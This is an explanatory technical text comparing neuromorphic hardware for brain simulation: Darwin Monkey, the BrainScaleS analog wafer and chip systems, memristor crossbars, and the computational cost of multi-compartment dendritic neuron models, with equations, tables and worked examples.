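In August 2025, Zhejiang University unveiled Darwin Monkey, a machine with 960 Darwin3 chips. insideHPC's *Chinese Researchers Unveil ‘Brain-Like’ Computer with 2 Billion Pulsed Neurons* (2025), citing the Xinhua news agency, puts its capacity at over 2 billion neurons and 100 billion synapses, and its typical power at about 2,000 watts. The neuron count is close to the number of chips multiplied by the 2.35 million neurons each can hold, so it describes what the hardware could hold, like the figures for SpiNNaker2 machines.

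Live Science's *China's 'Darwin Monkey' is the world's largest brain-inspired supercomputer* calls the machine roughly comparable to a macaque's brain and reports that its builders hope neuroscientists will use it for simulations. The comparison doesn't hold for synapses, because Darwin Monkey has only about 50 per neuron and its total is only slightly more than the 89 billion in a mouse's neocortex. If each neuron had as many synapses as a cortical neuron does, the machine would hold about 26 million neurons. Storing 100 trillion synapses would take 1,000 such machines and 2 megawatts, almost the same power as with Hala Point. Like the Hala Point estimate, this one relies on a stated capacity that no published brain model has tested.

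## BrainScaleS: analog circuits that run faster than biology

BrainScaleS, a family of machines developed mainly at Heidelberg University, gives each neuron an electronic circuit whose voltage follows the neuron equation. SpiNNaker and Loihi 2 instead calculate each neuron's voltage one time step at a time. The BrainScaleS circuits usually run 1,000 or 10,000 times faster than biology, but their components are imprecise, and users may lose some of a network's synapses.

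### A circuit that obeys the neuron equation

A capacitor stores electric charge, and its voltage V changes as current flows in or out. Suppose a conductance g connects the capacitor to a fixed voltage E. Charge then leaks away in proportion to the difference between V and E, while the synapses supply a current I:

C · dV/dt = −g · (V − E) + I

Here C is the capacitance. Dividing by g gives the first equation of the leaky integrate-and-fire model, with τₘ = C/g and R = 1/g. A biological neuron follows the same equation because its membrane also stores charge and lets some of it leak.

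Transistors provide the conductance. In BrainScaleS-2, the current version, they form a small amplifier whose output current is proportional to the difference between two voltages (Billaudelle, Weis and colleagues, 2022, *An accurate and flexible analog emulation of AdEx neuron dynamics in silicon*). A control current sets the conductance. Other circuits send a digital spike when V crosses the threshold, then hold the capacitor at the reset voltage for a set time.

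The synapses work in a similar way. Each arriving spike triggers a current pulse of about 4 nanoseconds, whose height is proportional to the synapse's weight (Schemmel, Billaudelle and colleagues, 2020, *Accelerated Analog Neuromorphic Computing*). The pulses from all of a neuron circuit's synapses add up on a shared wire, and the wire's capacitance and resistance make the combined signal decay exponentially, as in the model's second equation. Each synapse stores its own weight, so delivering a spike doesn't require fetching the weight from a separate memory.

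The speed comes from the time constant, C/g. In the cortical microcircuit, a resistance of 40 megaohms and a time constant of 10 ms imply a conductance of 25 nanosiemens (nS) and a capacitance of 250 picofarads (pF). The capacitor in a BrainScaleS-2 neuron holds at most about 2.5 pF:

| | Capacitance | Conductance | Time constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model neuron | 250 pF | 25 nS | 10 ms |
| Circuit 1,000 times faster | 2.5 pF | 250 nS | 10 microseconds |
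| Circuit 10,000 times faster | 2.5 pF | 2,500 nS | 1 microsecond |

A circuit with a hundredth of the capacitance and 10 times the conductance of a biological neuron runs 1,000 times faster. Every other time constant has to shrink by the same factor. At 10,000 times real time, the microcircuit's synaptic current would have to fade within 50 nanoseconds. All the circuits work at once, so a large network runs as fast as a small one.

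The same physics makes it impossible to pause a run, because charge keeps leaking from the capacitors and there are no time steps between which the machine could wait for late spikes. A circuit also can't simulate several neurons in turn, as Heinemann and Schemmel (2026) point out in *A Unified Interconnection Network for Chiplet-Based Scaling of the BrainScaleS Neuromorphic System*, so the number of circuits limits the size of the network. While SpiNNaker's users could slow the microcircuit down until the machine kept up, BrainScaleS users can only change the speed before a run, by changing the conductances within the range the circuits allow.

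### A whole wafer and a single chip

Chip makers normally cut a silicon wafer into separate chips. BrainScaleS-1 keeps a 20-centimetre wafer whole and adds about 160,000 connections across the borders between its 384 chips, according to *From Clean Room to Machine Room* (Schmidt, Montes and colleagues, 2023). Forty-eight FPGA boards around the wafer send spikes in, record those that come out and connect the machine to ordinary computers. The Heidelberg installation has 20 such wafers.

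| | BrainScaleS-1 wafer | BrainScaleS-2 chip |
|---|---|---|
| Process node | 180 nm | 65 nm |
| Neuron circuits | 196,608 | 512 |
| Synapses | 44 million | 131,072 |
| Synapses per neuron circuit | 220 to 224 | 256 |
| Usual speed relative to biology | 10,000 times | 1,000 times |
| Long-term learning | spike-timing-dependent plasticity | programmable |

Users can join neuron circuits to get neurons with more inputs. On BrainScaleS-1, up to 64 circuits can form one neuron with about 14,000 synapses. A microcircuit neuron with 3,880 inputs needs 18 circuits, so a wafer can hold at most about 10,900 such neurons. On BrainScaleS-2, the same neuron needs 16 circuits, so a chip can hold 32. Schöfmann and colleagues calculate that the full microcircuit would require over 2,000 BrainScaleS-2 chips for its synapses alone. At 32 neurons per chip, it would require about 2,400 chips.

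The neurons are analog, but spikes travel between them as digital addresses. Up to 64 neurons share a wire, and a synapse produces a current only when the address on the wire matches the one it is set to. This lets users build many different networks from the same fixed circuits.

BrainScaleS-1 supports only one family of learning rules, which Schemmel's group considers its main shortcoming. BrainScaleS-2 adds two small processors beside the analog circuits. Each synapse measures the time between an incoming spike and the neuron's own spike, and converters digitize these measurements. The processors then apply a user-written learning rule and store the new weights in the synapses. They can also change a synapse's address, which rewires the network. *Structural plasticity on an accelerated analog neuromorphic hardware system* (2019) reports that the processors can also simulate an environment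 for the network to interact with.

Unlike the analog circuits, the processors take longer when there is more to compute. On an early version of the chip they ran at 100 MHz. At 1,000 times real time, this gives a processor 100,000 clock cycles per biological second, so it has to update many synapses at once.

### Calibrating the circuits

Manufacturing makes every transistor slightly different, which engineers call device mismatch, so neurons with identical settings behave differently. When Billaudelle's group set 128 neurons to their shortest membrane time constant, the average was 0.6 microseconds, with a spread of 0.2 microseconds. Mismatch stays the same from run to run, so calibration can correct much of it.

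On BrainScaleS-1, the software calibrates one parameter at a time. For the refractory period, the pause after each spike, the procedure is:

1. Set the resting voltage above the threshold, so that the neuron fires continuously.
2. Set the current that controls the pause to its maximum, which makes the pause as short as possible, and measure the interval between spikes.
3. Try lower currents. The increase in the interval is the refractory period at each setting.
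4. Fit a curve to the results and store it. The software can then look up the current that gives this neuron the desired pause.

BrainScaleS-1 stores its settings as electric charge on isolated transistor gates. Rewriting a setting never leaves exactly the same charge, and calibration cannot remove an error that changes with each rewrite. BrainScaleS-2 stores its settings digitally and keeps refreshing the analog values from them. After calibration, all 128 neurons in Billaudelle's test reproduced a range of firing patterns known from biology, with slight differences in the number and timing of spikes.

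Synapses are harder to calibrate because there are so many. A wafer has 44 million of them, and its instruments can record only 12 neuron voltages at once. Schmidt's group therefore measured a sample of synapses and applied the average relation between stored weight and effect to the whole wafer. Each weight has only 4 bits, or 16 levels. In *Characterization and Compensation of Network-Level Anomalies in Mixed-Signal Neuromorphic Modeling Platforms*, Petrovici, Vogginger and colleagues (2014) cite test measurements suggesting that the actual weights still vary by at least 20 percent around their targets.

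A whole wafer also contains defects that cannot be cut out. Automatic tests find the faulty parts, and the software avoids them. On one assembled wafer, about 8 percent of the chips could not host neurons, and the tests excluded 0.7 percent of the synapses examined.

### Fitting the network and losing synapses

Users describe their network in PyNN, as on SpiNNaker. The software assigns each neuron to a group of circuits, sets switches to route the spikes, and converts the model's parameters into circuit settings. If it finds no route or no free synapse for a connection, it leaves that connection out.

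Vogginger and Mayr (2026), in *Synapse Loss Estimation for the BrainScaleS Wafer-scale Neuromorphic System*, studied these losses in random networks. Each chip has 224 input circuits for its synapses, and each can receive spikes from at most 59 neurons, because technical constraints rule out 5 of the 64 addresses. This limits a chip to spikes from 13,216 different neurons. In theory, a network of that size with a connection probability of 1 percent should lose almost no synapses, but the mapping software began to lose some at 6,000 neurons and lost over 10 percent at 10,000. With a connection probability of 5 percent, losses began at about 4,000 neurons and exceeded 25 percent at 10,000.

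Much of the extra loss occurs because the hardware has only one in eight of the possible switches between the wires and the input circuits, so some wires cannot reach a free input. Vogginger and Mayr used the first generation of mapping software and expect newer software to do better. In a random network, stronger weights can partly make up for missing inputs, but they could not replace the lost wiring of a particular brain.

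### Checking for distortion

Delays are another source of error. A spike takes between 120 and about 220 nanoseconds to cross the wafer and take effect, which equals 1.2 to 2.2 ms of biological time when the system runs 10,000 times faster than real time. Users cannot adjust these delays. The shortest delay in the microcircuit, 0.1 ms, would have to last 10 nanoseconds on the hardware.

Petrovici's group proposes a way to find out whether such errors matter for a given model. The user first chooses measurable features of the network's activity and simulates the original model on an ordinary computer. The user then adds the expected distortions to the simulation one at a time, such as missing synapses, noisy weights or fixed delays, and looks for changes to the model that restore its behaviour. Finally, the user runs the corrected model with all the distortions together and compares the results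 with the original simulation. The group tried this on three cortical networks, using a detailed software model of the wafer instead of the real one.

### The microcircuit on a wafer

*Demonstrating the Advantages of Analog Wafer-Scale Neuromorphic Hardware* (Schmidt, Grübl and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known brain model to run on BrainScaleS-1, a reduced version of the cortical microcircuit. It has a tenth of the original's neurons (7,712) and less than 1 percent of its synapses (2.37 million). Each neuron receives about 300 inputs instead of 3,880.

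Most of the reduction in synapses was deliberate. The group cut both the number of neurons and the inputs per neuron by the same factor, which keeps the connection probabilities unchanged and would leave about 3 million synapses. The final count suggests that mapping cost roughly another fifth. The group also made several other changes:

- They strengthened the weights to make up for the missing inputs.
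- They replaced the random background spikes with a constant drive.
- They lengthened the synaptic time constants, because the circuits could not match the original ones.
- They made the effect of each spike depend on the receiving neuron's voltage, as the circuits require.

They then simulated the same altered model in NEST, randomly varying the neuron parameters to represent mismatch. The eight populations had similar firing-rate distributions on the wafer and in NEST. This shows that the wafer ran the altered model reasonably well, but the test did not cover spike timing or correlations between neurons. The test is also weak evidence about the original microcircuit, which was modeled at full density to avoid the uncertain effects of downscaling. Senk and colleagues leave the run out of their main speed comparison because of its reduced size.

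In a second, simpler network of 2,083 neurons, the wafer and NEST gave different results when neurons fired more than 30 to 50 times per second. At those rates the synaptic input circuits saturate, so additional spikes have less effect than they should.

The wafer ran the reduced microcircuit 10,000 times faster than real time and delivered 162 billion synaptic events per second, at an estimated energy of under 12 nanojoules each. The four IPUs that run the full microcircuit deliver about 22 billion events per second, even though their model is much larger.

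### Spikes between chips have to speed up too

When neurons run 10,000 times faster, they send 10,000 times as many spikes per second, and each spike has one ten-thousandth of the time to arrive. Connections on the wafer can meet both demands, but links off the wafer have difficulty doing so.

Vogginger, Thanasoulis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Off-wafer Pulse Communication in BrainScaleS Neuromorphic System*, measured the links between the wafer's chips and the FPGAs. A link can send at most 25 million spikes per second from a chip, or 2,500 per biological second. That is about five for each of the chip's 512 neuron circuits, little more than the average firing rate in the cortex. Toward the chip, the links began to lose irregularly timed spikes at about 1,600 per biological second. Even at lower rates, spikes that came close together had to queue, which changed their timing.

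BrainScaleS-2 makes the problem easier by running at 1,000 times real time instead of 10,000. In *The BrainScaleS-2 multi-chip system* (2025), Ilmberger and Schemmel connected chips through FPGAs and measured a chip-to-chip delay of 0.9 to 1.3 microseconds. This equals 0.9 to 1.3 ms of biological time, which is realistic for many connections. At 10,000 times real time, the same delay would equal 9 to 13 ms, about as long as the membrane time constant.

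Their prototype had four chips. The design allows 12 chips per circuit board and at least 120 in a rack, with an extra delay of about 0.4 microseconds between boards. A rack of 120 chips would have 15.7 million synapses, about 5 percent of what the microcircuit needs. Schemmel's group wrote in 2020 about extending BrainScaleS-2 to several hundred wafers, but according to Vogginger and Mayr, it had not been scaled up to even one wafer as of October 2026.

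Heinemann and Schemmel propose replacing the FPGAs with small routing chips that link each BrainScaleS-2 chip directly to its neighbours in a grid. The links resend damaged configuration data but not damaged spikes, because a resent spike would arrive too late. In simulation, a spike took 16 nanoseconds to reach the next chip. One link could carry a billion spikes per second, four times as many as the full microcircuit would produce at this speed.

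Spikes would still take longer to travel farther in a large system. In a grid of 2,400 chips, about 49 by 49, a spike would need at least 1.5 microseconds to go from corner to corner, slightly longer than on the existing FPGA system. A final design would probably be slower, because the simulation used a simpler spike router than a working machine would need.

### When the speed pays off

The speed is of little use for short runs. Schmidt and colleagues needed about a minute to configure the wafer for the first time. After that, changing the weights or inputs and simulating 10 seconds of biological time took about 10 seconds, but the network itself ran for only one millisecond of that. Because of this overhead, four IPUs would finish sooner on any run shorter than about four minutes of biological time, not counting their own set-up time, and they would simulate the full microcircuit.

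In a long run, however, the group simulated over a year of biological time in 53 minutes with the reduced microcircuit, and found that its firing rates were still stable. The IPUs would take 16 days to simulate a year of the full model.

An experiment that needs long, varied input loses part of this advantage. The connection to the host computer is too slow to supply spikes during a run, so each FPGA must store them beforehand. Vogginger and colleagues calculate that an FPGA's memory holds enough spikes to stimulate 1,000 neurons ten times per second for 3.5 hours of biological time, which the wafer emulates in 1.3 seconds. The year-long run avoided the problem because its input was constant.

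Long learning experiments could benefit most from this speed, because all the synapses measure spike timing at once. At 1,000 times real time, a day of learning would take 86 seconds, though the year-long microcircuit run involved no learning. BrainScaleS-2 can run a wide range of learning rules, and in *Integrating programmable plasticity in experiment descriptions for analog neuromorphic hardware*, Spilger, Müller and Schemmel (2024) introduced software that lets users describe a network and its learning rule together. But each chip has only 512 neuron circuits, so a long learning experiment on a cortical network of realistic density would need a much larger BrainScaleS-2 system than anyone has built.

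## Storing synapses in memristor arrays

Each synapse on a BrainScaleS-1 wafer takes up about 700 square micrometres of silicon. At that density, the human brain's 100 trillion synapses would need 2.3 million wafers. Memristors could make synapses far smaller. A memristor is a two-terminal device whose resistance changes when it receives a strong enough voltage pulse, and it keeps the new resistance without power. A grid of memristors can store a network's weights and multiply inputs by them.

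### How a crossbar multiplies

In a crossbar, each horizontal wire (row) carries the spikes of one input, each vertical wire (column) leads to a neuron, and a memristor joins the two wires at every crossing. The memristor's conductance G (the inverse of its resistance) represents the synapse's weight. When an input spikes, a driver circuit briefly puts a small voltage V on its row. By Ohm's law, every memristor on that row passes a current of G × V into its column. The currents in a column add up, so the neuron receives a current proportional to the summed weights of the inputs that spiked.

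A conductance can't be negative, so arrays with signed weights usually give each neuron two columns and subtract one current from the other, as *HARP* (2026) describes. The table shows three inputs and two neurons, with conductances in microsiemens (µS). Inputs 1 and 3 spike together at 0.2 volts:

| | Neuron A, plus | Neuron A, minus | Neuron B, plus | Neuron B, minus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 (spikes) | 100 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
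| Input 2 (silent) | 50 | 10 | 80 | 10 |
| Input 3 (spikes) | 10 | 40 | 10 | 120 |
| Column current | 22 µA | 10 µA | 8 µA | 26 µA |

Neuron A receives 22 − 10 = 12 microamperes (µA) and moves toward its threshold. Neuron B receives 8 − 26 = −18 µA and moves away from it. All four columns produce their sums at the same time, and a larger array would take hardly any longer. An array with N rows and N columns performs N² multiplications at once, according to *Design Space Exploration for ReRAM-based Architectures to Address Scaling Non-idealities* (2026). These multiplications carry out the delivery phase of a simulation, which other machines spend mostly on fetching weights from memory.

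### Resistive and phase-change memory

Resistive memory (RRAM) has a thin oxide layer between two metal electrodes. A voltage pulse forms a conducting filament through the oxide, and a pulse of the opposite polarity breaks it. The shape of the filament determines the conductance. Phase-change memory uses a material that conducts well as a crystal and poorly when its atoms are disordered. A short, strong current pulse melts a small region, which then cools too fast to crystallise. A longer, weaker pulse recrystallises it.

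Neither device responds identically to every pulse, so the control circuit applies a pulse, measures the conductance and repeats until the value is close enough. *Fully Integrated Memristive Spiking Neural Network with Analog Neurons* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports measurements of an RRAM chip made in Hong Kong. *Analogue Phase Change Computational Memory with High Precision Reads* (Syed, Coccia and colleagues, 2026) describes an improved phase-change cell from IBM.

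| | RRAM, Hong Kong | Phase-change, IBM |
|---|---|---|
| Array | 128 × 24 | 10 × 8 |
| Levels shown per cell | 15 | 18 |
| Writing error | standard deviation of 5.47 µS | within 2 percent of target |
| Drift | none noticeable in 24 hours | median coefficient of 0.006 |

The RRAM array cannot reliably store as many distinct values as it has levels, because the levels are 10 µS apart and an error of 5.47 µS can easily leave a cell closer to the wrong level. In addition, 5.53 percent of the devices were stuck at a very low conductance. On IBM's small array, complete multiplications were accurate to just over 5 bits, compared with 3 or 4 bits for most earlier chips.

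Two kinds of variation cause these errors. *A Comparative Study of Digital Memristor-Based Processing-In-Memory* (2026) separates variation between devices from variation between successive writes to the same device. *Memristor Technologies for Dynamic Vision Sensors* (2026) puts the variation between writes at 3 to 10 percent for metal oxides. It also reports that most of the devices it reviewed last between a million and a billion writes. IBM's cell survived a million writes in testing.

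Writing one bit takes about 50 femtojoules in RRAM and about 10,000 in phase-change memory, according to *Nanoscale memristive devices* (2026), compared with about 1 in on-chip SRAM. Memristors therefore suit weights that rarely change.

### The area of 100 trillion cells

*CrossNets* (2003) predicted that a wafer of 10 by 10 centimetres could eventually hold a cortex-sized circuit with 100 trillion synapses and run it about a million times faster than biology. Each synapse would have to fit into a square 10 nanometres wide. The tightest wires on current chips are about 30 nanometres apart, so an ideal crossbar with the same number of synapses would measure 30 by 30 centimetres.

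Real cells are much larger because each one needs a transistor to select it. Without these transistors, current also flows through neighbouring memristors, along "sneak paths", and corrupts the sums (*Design of CMOS-memristor hybrid synapse*). The transistor also has to carry the programming current, so it can't be very small. Syed's group cut the current at which programming begins from about 500 µA in a conventional phase-change cell to 90 µA, and to 50 µA in a second version, which should allow smaller transistors. The cell in *OTTER* (2026), made in a 28 nm process, has two transistors.

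*Mosaic* (Dalgaty, Moro and colleagues, 2024) describes RRAM cells made in a 130 nm process, with transistors 650 nanometres wide. Each transistor also needs room along its length for a source, gate and drain, so each cell takes up at least 0.25 square micrometres, nearly 300 times the area of the ideal cell.

Drivers and converters add even more area. *Turning a Flaw into Feature* (Maier, 2026) reports that the supporting circuits of a 40 nm phase-change chip from Peking University occupy 0.28 square millimetres. The chip's largest weight matrix is 128 by 128, with two cells per weight. If the circuits serve one such matrix, they take up 8.5 square micrometres per cell.

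| Basis | Area per cell | Area for 100 trillion cells |
|---|---|---|
| *CrossNets* forecast | 0.0001 µm² | 0.01 m² |
| Ideal crossbar, wires 30 nm apart | 0.0009 µm² | 0.09 m² |
| Cell with a 130 nm transistor | 0.25 µm² | 25 m² |
| Supporting circuits of the 40 nm chip | 8.5 µm² | 850 m² |

These figures assume one cell per synapse, which would be enough if excitatory and inhibitory neurons had separate arrays. The last figure is equivalent to about 12,000 standard 30-centimetre wafers, not many fewer than the 16,000 Cerebras wafers needed to store the same synapses digitally. The comparison is rough, because Cerebras uses a much newer process and the digital figure includes targets and delays. *Probabilistic Memory for Trustworthy Edge Intelligence* (2026) similarly reports a simulation in which replacing SRAM cells with RRAM in a 32 kB array with converters reduced the area per bit by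 only 39.7 percent.

Larger arrays would help because doubling the number of rows and columns quadruples the cells but only doubles the drivers and converters. But longer wires have more resistance, so cells far from the driver receive less voltage, and the summed current in each column becomes harder to handle.

Spiking networks can avoid converters by feeding the column current into an analog neuron, as the Hong Kong chip does. But the neuron circuits also take up space. *Self-Oscillatory Neuron-like Devices for Unconventional Computing Applications* notes that a conventional neuron circuit needs dozens of transistors and is wider than the spacing between the crossbar's columns.

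### Most crossings would be empty

*Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* (2026), a design study, calls such arrays a natural substrate for brain emulation, because synapses far outnumber neurons and each weight needs only one cell. This is true only if every cell holds a synapse. A crossbar has a cell for every possible connection, and brains use few of them:

| Network | Cells in a full crossbar | Share in use |
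|---|---|---|
| Cortical microcircuit | 6.0 billion | 5 percent |
| Fruit fly brain | 19 billion | 1 in 1,300 |
| Human brain | 7.4 × 10²¹ | 1 in 74 million |

Even with the ideal 30-nanometre cells, a full crossbar for the human brain would cover 6.7 square kilometres.

The empty cells would also disturb the result, because a memristor never switches off completely. Dalgaty's group measured a ratio of about 10 between the high and low conductances in one of their arrays. If the microcircuit's synapses have half the maximum conductance on average and the empty cells have a tenth of the maximum, the 95 percent of cells that are empty would contribute almost four times as much current as the synapses. Subtracting the current of a second column removes the average error but leaves the random differences between cells.

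The usual solution is to divide the network into small crossbars. In the Mosaic design, each neuron tile is a crossbar for a few closely connected neurons, and routing tiles between them carry spikes farther. A routing tile also contains memristors, but they only pass or block spikes:

1. A neuron fires, and its tile sends the spike to the routing tiles on all four sides.
2. In each routing tile, the spike drives a current through a memristor for each possible exit.
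3. If the current exceeds a threshold, the tile sends a fresh spike through that exit. Otherwise the spike stops there.
4. The next tile either routes the spike onward in the same way or applies it to its own neurons.

Dalgaty and colleagues calculate that the tiled design needs almost ten times fewer memristors than a single crossbar for 1,024 neurons with four per tile, but saves none for 128 neurons. The design needs more routing tiles than neuron tiles, and each step to a neighbouring tile takes 25 nanoseconds and uses 1.6 picojoules, four times the energy of delivering a spike within a tile.

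These overheads were low in the tests because 95 percent of spikes stayed within their own tile. Dalgaty's group had trained the networks to avoid long connections, which lowered their accuracy in detecting abnormal heartbeats by about 3 percentage points. A measured brain can't be retrained this way without changing its wiring. If a tile held 256 neurons from the microcircuit, connected at its average rate of 5 percent, each neuron would receive only 13 of its 3,880 inputs from its own tile. Grouping strongly connected neurons would raise that number, but most spikes would still travel between tiles.

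Another option is to fill the crossbar with actual synapses and have a digital router send each spike to the right cells. This requires an address for each synapse or group of synapses. A two-byte address for every synapse would take four times as many bits as a 16-level memristor stores, cancelling much of the saving.

### Delays need extra rows or extra memory

A crossbar stores the strength of each synapse but not its transmission delay. Digital simulators handle delays with input buffers, but in a crossbar a spike reaches every neuron on its row at the same moment.

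One remedy is to give each sending neuron a separate row for every delay and apply its spike to those rows in turn. The microcircuit's delays span up to 60 time steps, so its crossbar would grow from 6 billion cells to 360 billion, of which only one in 1,200 would be used. Rounding the delays to five values would reduce this to five rows per neuron, but it would change the model, so the user would have to check whether its activity stayed the same. Short-term changes in synaptic strength would also need extra circuits, because the memristor holds only the weight.

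### Drift in a copied brain

After programming, a phase-change cell's conductance falls slowly as the disordered material settles. The standard formula is

G(t) = G₀ · (t / t₀)^(−ν)

where G₀ is the conductance at time t₀ after programming and ν is the drift coefficient. With IBM's median of 0.006, a cell loses 10 percent of its conductance between one second and one year after programming, assuming that the formula holds for that long. With a coefficient of 0.1 it would lose 82 percent. Syed and colleagues report that drift in conventional cells is up to 20 times stronger than in theirs.

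The drift coefficient depends on the stored level and varies between devices, so some synapses weaken more than others. An amplifier could make up for a uniform loss, but it would not correct these differences. In a copied brain, uneven drift would gradually change the relative strengths of the connections, which are thought to hold its memories.

The machine could periodically rewrite the weights, but it would need the correct values. A digital copy of 100 trillion weights at 4 bits each would take 50 TB, and the array was supposed to make such a copy unnecessary. The copy would also go out of date as soon as the brain learned something. Rounding each cell to its nearest level wouldn't need a copy, but it would erase any learned change smaller than half a level.

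Learning could correct some of these errors, because a network that adjusts its weights according to its own output adapts to the conductances it actually has, including the faulty ones. Networks trained for a task also tolerate a fair amount of noise. In simulations of the Hong Kong chip, accuracy in recognising hand gestures stayed above 93 percent with 6 percent of the devices stuck and a writing error of up to 6 µS. The network's output is the gesture whose neuron fires most often, so small errors in weights or spike times rarely change it.

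This is a good argument for using memristors in networks that learn from scratch, but it is weaker for emulation, because many different sets of weights can produce the same firing rates or task answers. A learning rule that restores normal activity after drift may not restore a particular person's memories.

Constant learning would also wear the devices out. If the two neurons connected by a synapse each fire 3.2 times per second, a rule based on spike timing updates the synapse 6.4 times per second. A device that lasts for a million writes would fail after 1.8 days of biological time, and one that lasts for a billion writes would fail after five years. The best RRAM in *Nanoscale memristive devices* lasts for 100 billion writes, enough for a human lifetime. Simulating 100 trillion synapses in real time, with one bit written per update, would take 32 watts for the writes with RRAM and 6.4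 kilowatts with phase-change memory, not counting repeated pulses and measurements.

### What has run so far

Recent chips that combine such devices with spiking neuron circuits have only about a dozen neurons. The Hong Kong chip has 12 neurons and 1,536 weights, each stored in a pair of memristors. Only the last of the gesture network's three layers, with 11 neurons, ran on the chip, and a computer simulated the other two. The network recognised 93.06 percent of the gestures and processed each 1.5-second recording 50,000 times faster than real time. *A scalable neural network emulator with MRAM-based mixed-signal circuits* describes a chip with magnetic memory cells, 16 inputs, 16 outputs and 3-bit weights. Dalgaty's group built and measured only small parts of their design, with four or eight memristors per tile circuit, and simulated the complete networks.

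The microcircuit has almost 200,000 times as many synapses as the Hong Kong chip has weights. *Neuromorphic hardware for sustainable AI data centers* (Vogginger, Rostami and colleagues, 2024) reviewed neuromorphic systems that were widely accessible and had mature software, and it left out memristor crossbars.

News reports can make the technology sound closer to brain simulation than it is. In July 2026, *Chinese team’s brain-mimicking chip ‘up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU’* (Chik, 2026) covered the 40 nm chip from Peking University. The university's own report, *PKU-led research team develops world’s first chip matching speed of human brain* (2026), called it the first chip to match the brain's "functioning speed". The chip reconstructs the folded surface of the cortex from medical scans. It uses a conventional neural network to calculate how a surface should deform, and it makes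 use of drift by letting the changing conductance set the size of each calculation step. One step takes 2.12 milliseconds (*A sub–10-millisecond neural dynamical system based on phase-change memristors*, 2026). The speedup over the GPU is for this imaging task, and the chip does not simulate the brain's neurons.

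## Running neurons with detailed dendrites

Nearly all the machines and results described so far involve point neurons. A real neuron's dendrites form a branching tree with ion channels along its length, and signals interact there before they reach the cell body. Models that include the tree divide it into compartments, often hundreds per neuron. The added detail hardly affects the number of spikes a machine has to deliver, but it multiplies the work of updating each neuron by thousands.

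### The equations for one compartment

Each compartment has its own voltage and exchanges current with its neighbours. In the form used by Hines and Carnevale (1997), in *The NEURON Simulation Environment*, the voltage V of compartment j follows the discrete cable equation:

Cⱼ · dVⱼ/dt = −Iⱼ + Σ gⱼₖ · (Vₖ − Vⱼ)

Cⱼ is the capacitance of compartment j, Iⱼ is the current leaving through its ion channels and synapses, and gⱼₖ is the conductance between compartments j and k. The sum covers only compartments that touch j. Halving the length of every compartment reduces the error by a factor of about four but doubles the computation.

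Ion channels are pores whose opening depends on the voltage. A sodium channel in a model tested by Landsmeer, Engelen and colleagues (2023), in *Tricking AI chips into Simulating the Human Brain*, passes this current:

I = g · m³ · h · (V − E)

m = 1 / (1 + exp(−(V + 30) / 5.5))

dh/dt = (h∞ − h) / τ, with h∞ = 1 / (1 + exp((V + 60) / 5.8)) and τ = 1.5 · exp(−(V + 40) / 33)

Here g is the conductance with all channels open, E is the voltage at which the current reverses, m describes how far the channels have opened, and h is the fraction still available. Suppose the voltage jumps from −60 to −30 mV. At −60 mV, m³ is almost zero and h is 0.5. After the jump, m³ rises at once to 0.125, so the conductance reaches about 6 percent of its maximum and sodium flows in. Over the next few milliseconds, h falls toward 0.006 and shuts the current off. This sequence produces spikes, so the model needs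 no threshold or reset rule.

### Solving a branching tree

Simulators advance the voltages by computing each compartment's new value from its neighbours' new values. Using the neighbours' old values would be simplest, but when compartments are strongly coupled, that method is unstable unless the time steps are extremely short. Because the new values are all unknown, a neuron with N compartments gives N equations to solve together. Standard elimination takes a number of operations proportional to N³, which is 27 million for 300 compartments.

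The Hines method needs a number of operations proportional to N, the number of compartments, because the compartments form a tree, which has no loops. Every tree has at least one tip that touches only one other compartment, so the program can eliminate that tip's equation in a few operations and repeat this with the smaller tree that remains.

Take a cell body S with two dendrites, A and B, and an input current at A. All three start at rest. With voltages in millivolts above rest and conductances in arbitrary units, the equations for one step might be:

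- 3A − S = 12
- 3B − S = 0
- 4S − A − B = 0

The method solves them in two passes:

1. Working inward, it rewrites the equations for the tips as A = 4 + S/3 and B = S/3.
2. It substitutes both into the third equation, which leaves 3.33 · S = 4, so S = 1.2.
3. Working back outward, it finds A = 4.4 and B = 0.4.

The signal is strongest in the dendrite where it arrived, weaker in the cell body and weakest in the other dendrite. Each compartment takes the same few operations, regardless of the dendritic tree's size or branching.

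### What a detailed neuron costs

Updating the sodium channel above takes 21 ordinary operations and three exponentials. If an exponential costs as much as ten ordinary operations, that comes to about 50 per step. A compartment with two such channels, plus its share of setting up and solving the equations, then needs about 120. Detailed models commonly use steps of 0.025 ms. The table compares a neuron of 300 compartments with a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, giving both the cortical microcircuit's firing rate and number of synapses:

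| | Point neuron | 300 compartments |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per step | 6 | 36,000 |
| Steps per simulated second | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Operations per simulated second | 60,000 | 1.4 billion |
| Synaptic events per simulated second | 12,400 | 12,400 |
| Operations per synaptic event | 5 | 116,000 |

The detailed neuron needs 24,000 times as many operations as a point neuron for the same spike traffic. Golosio and colleagues likewise write that communication between nodes limits large networks of point neurons, while solving the equations is the main load in multi-compartment models.

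Measurements on ordinary processors support this. Wybo, Ewert and colleagues (2026), in *A NEST-based framework unlocks massively parallel simulation of networks of multi-compartment neurons*, found that the Hines method took at most 17 percent of the running time for a single neuron. Most of the rest went to updating the channels, especially computing exponentials. Their network simulations also sped up almost in proportion to the number of processor cores, down to 16 neurons per core.

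Memory bandwidth, as well as arithmetic, can limit the speed of these models. If each compartment reads or writes ten 8-byte numbers per step, a 300-compartment neuron moves almost 1 GB per simulated second, compared with 87 kB of synapse data. A GPU with 1 TB per second of memory bandwidth could then run only about 1,000 such neurons in real time, unless it kept their data in cache. *Analytic Performance Modeling and Analysis of Detailed Neuron Simulations* (2019) found that the channel calculations do little arithmetic for each byte they load, and that some of their memory accesses are scattered.

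Simulating detailed dendrites suits general-purpose processors much better than spike delivery does. Every compartment runs the same equations, and most of the data can be stored in order in memory, so vector units and GPUs can process many compartments at once. Spike delivery is a tiny part of the work in these simulations, so a machine designed to make it efficient saves little.

The computing resources needed also depend on how many compartments a question requires. Wybo's group built neurons with only two compartments, one of which could produce the calcium spikes seen in real dendrites. After a context signal of 25 ms, groups of these neurons learned to fire together, while point neurons given the same signal did not. Simulating some effects of dendrites may therefore take far fewer resources than the table suggests, though a two-compartment model leaves out anything that depends on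 where along a dendrite an input arrives.

### Faster simulators and their baselines

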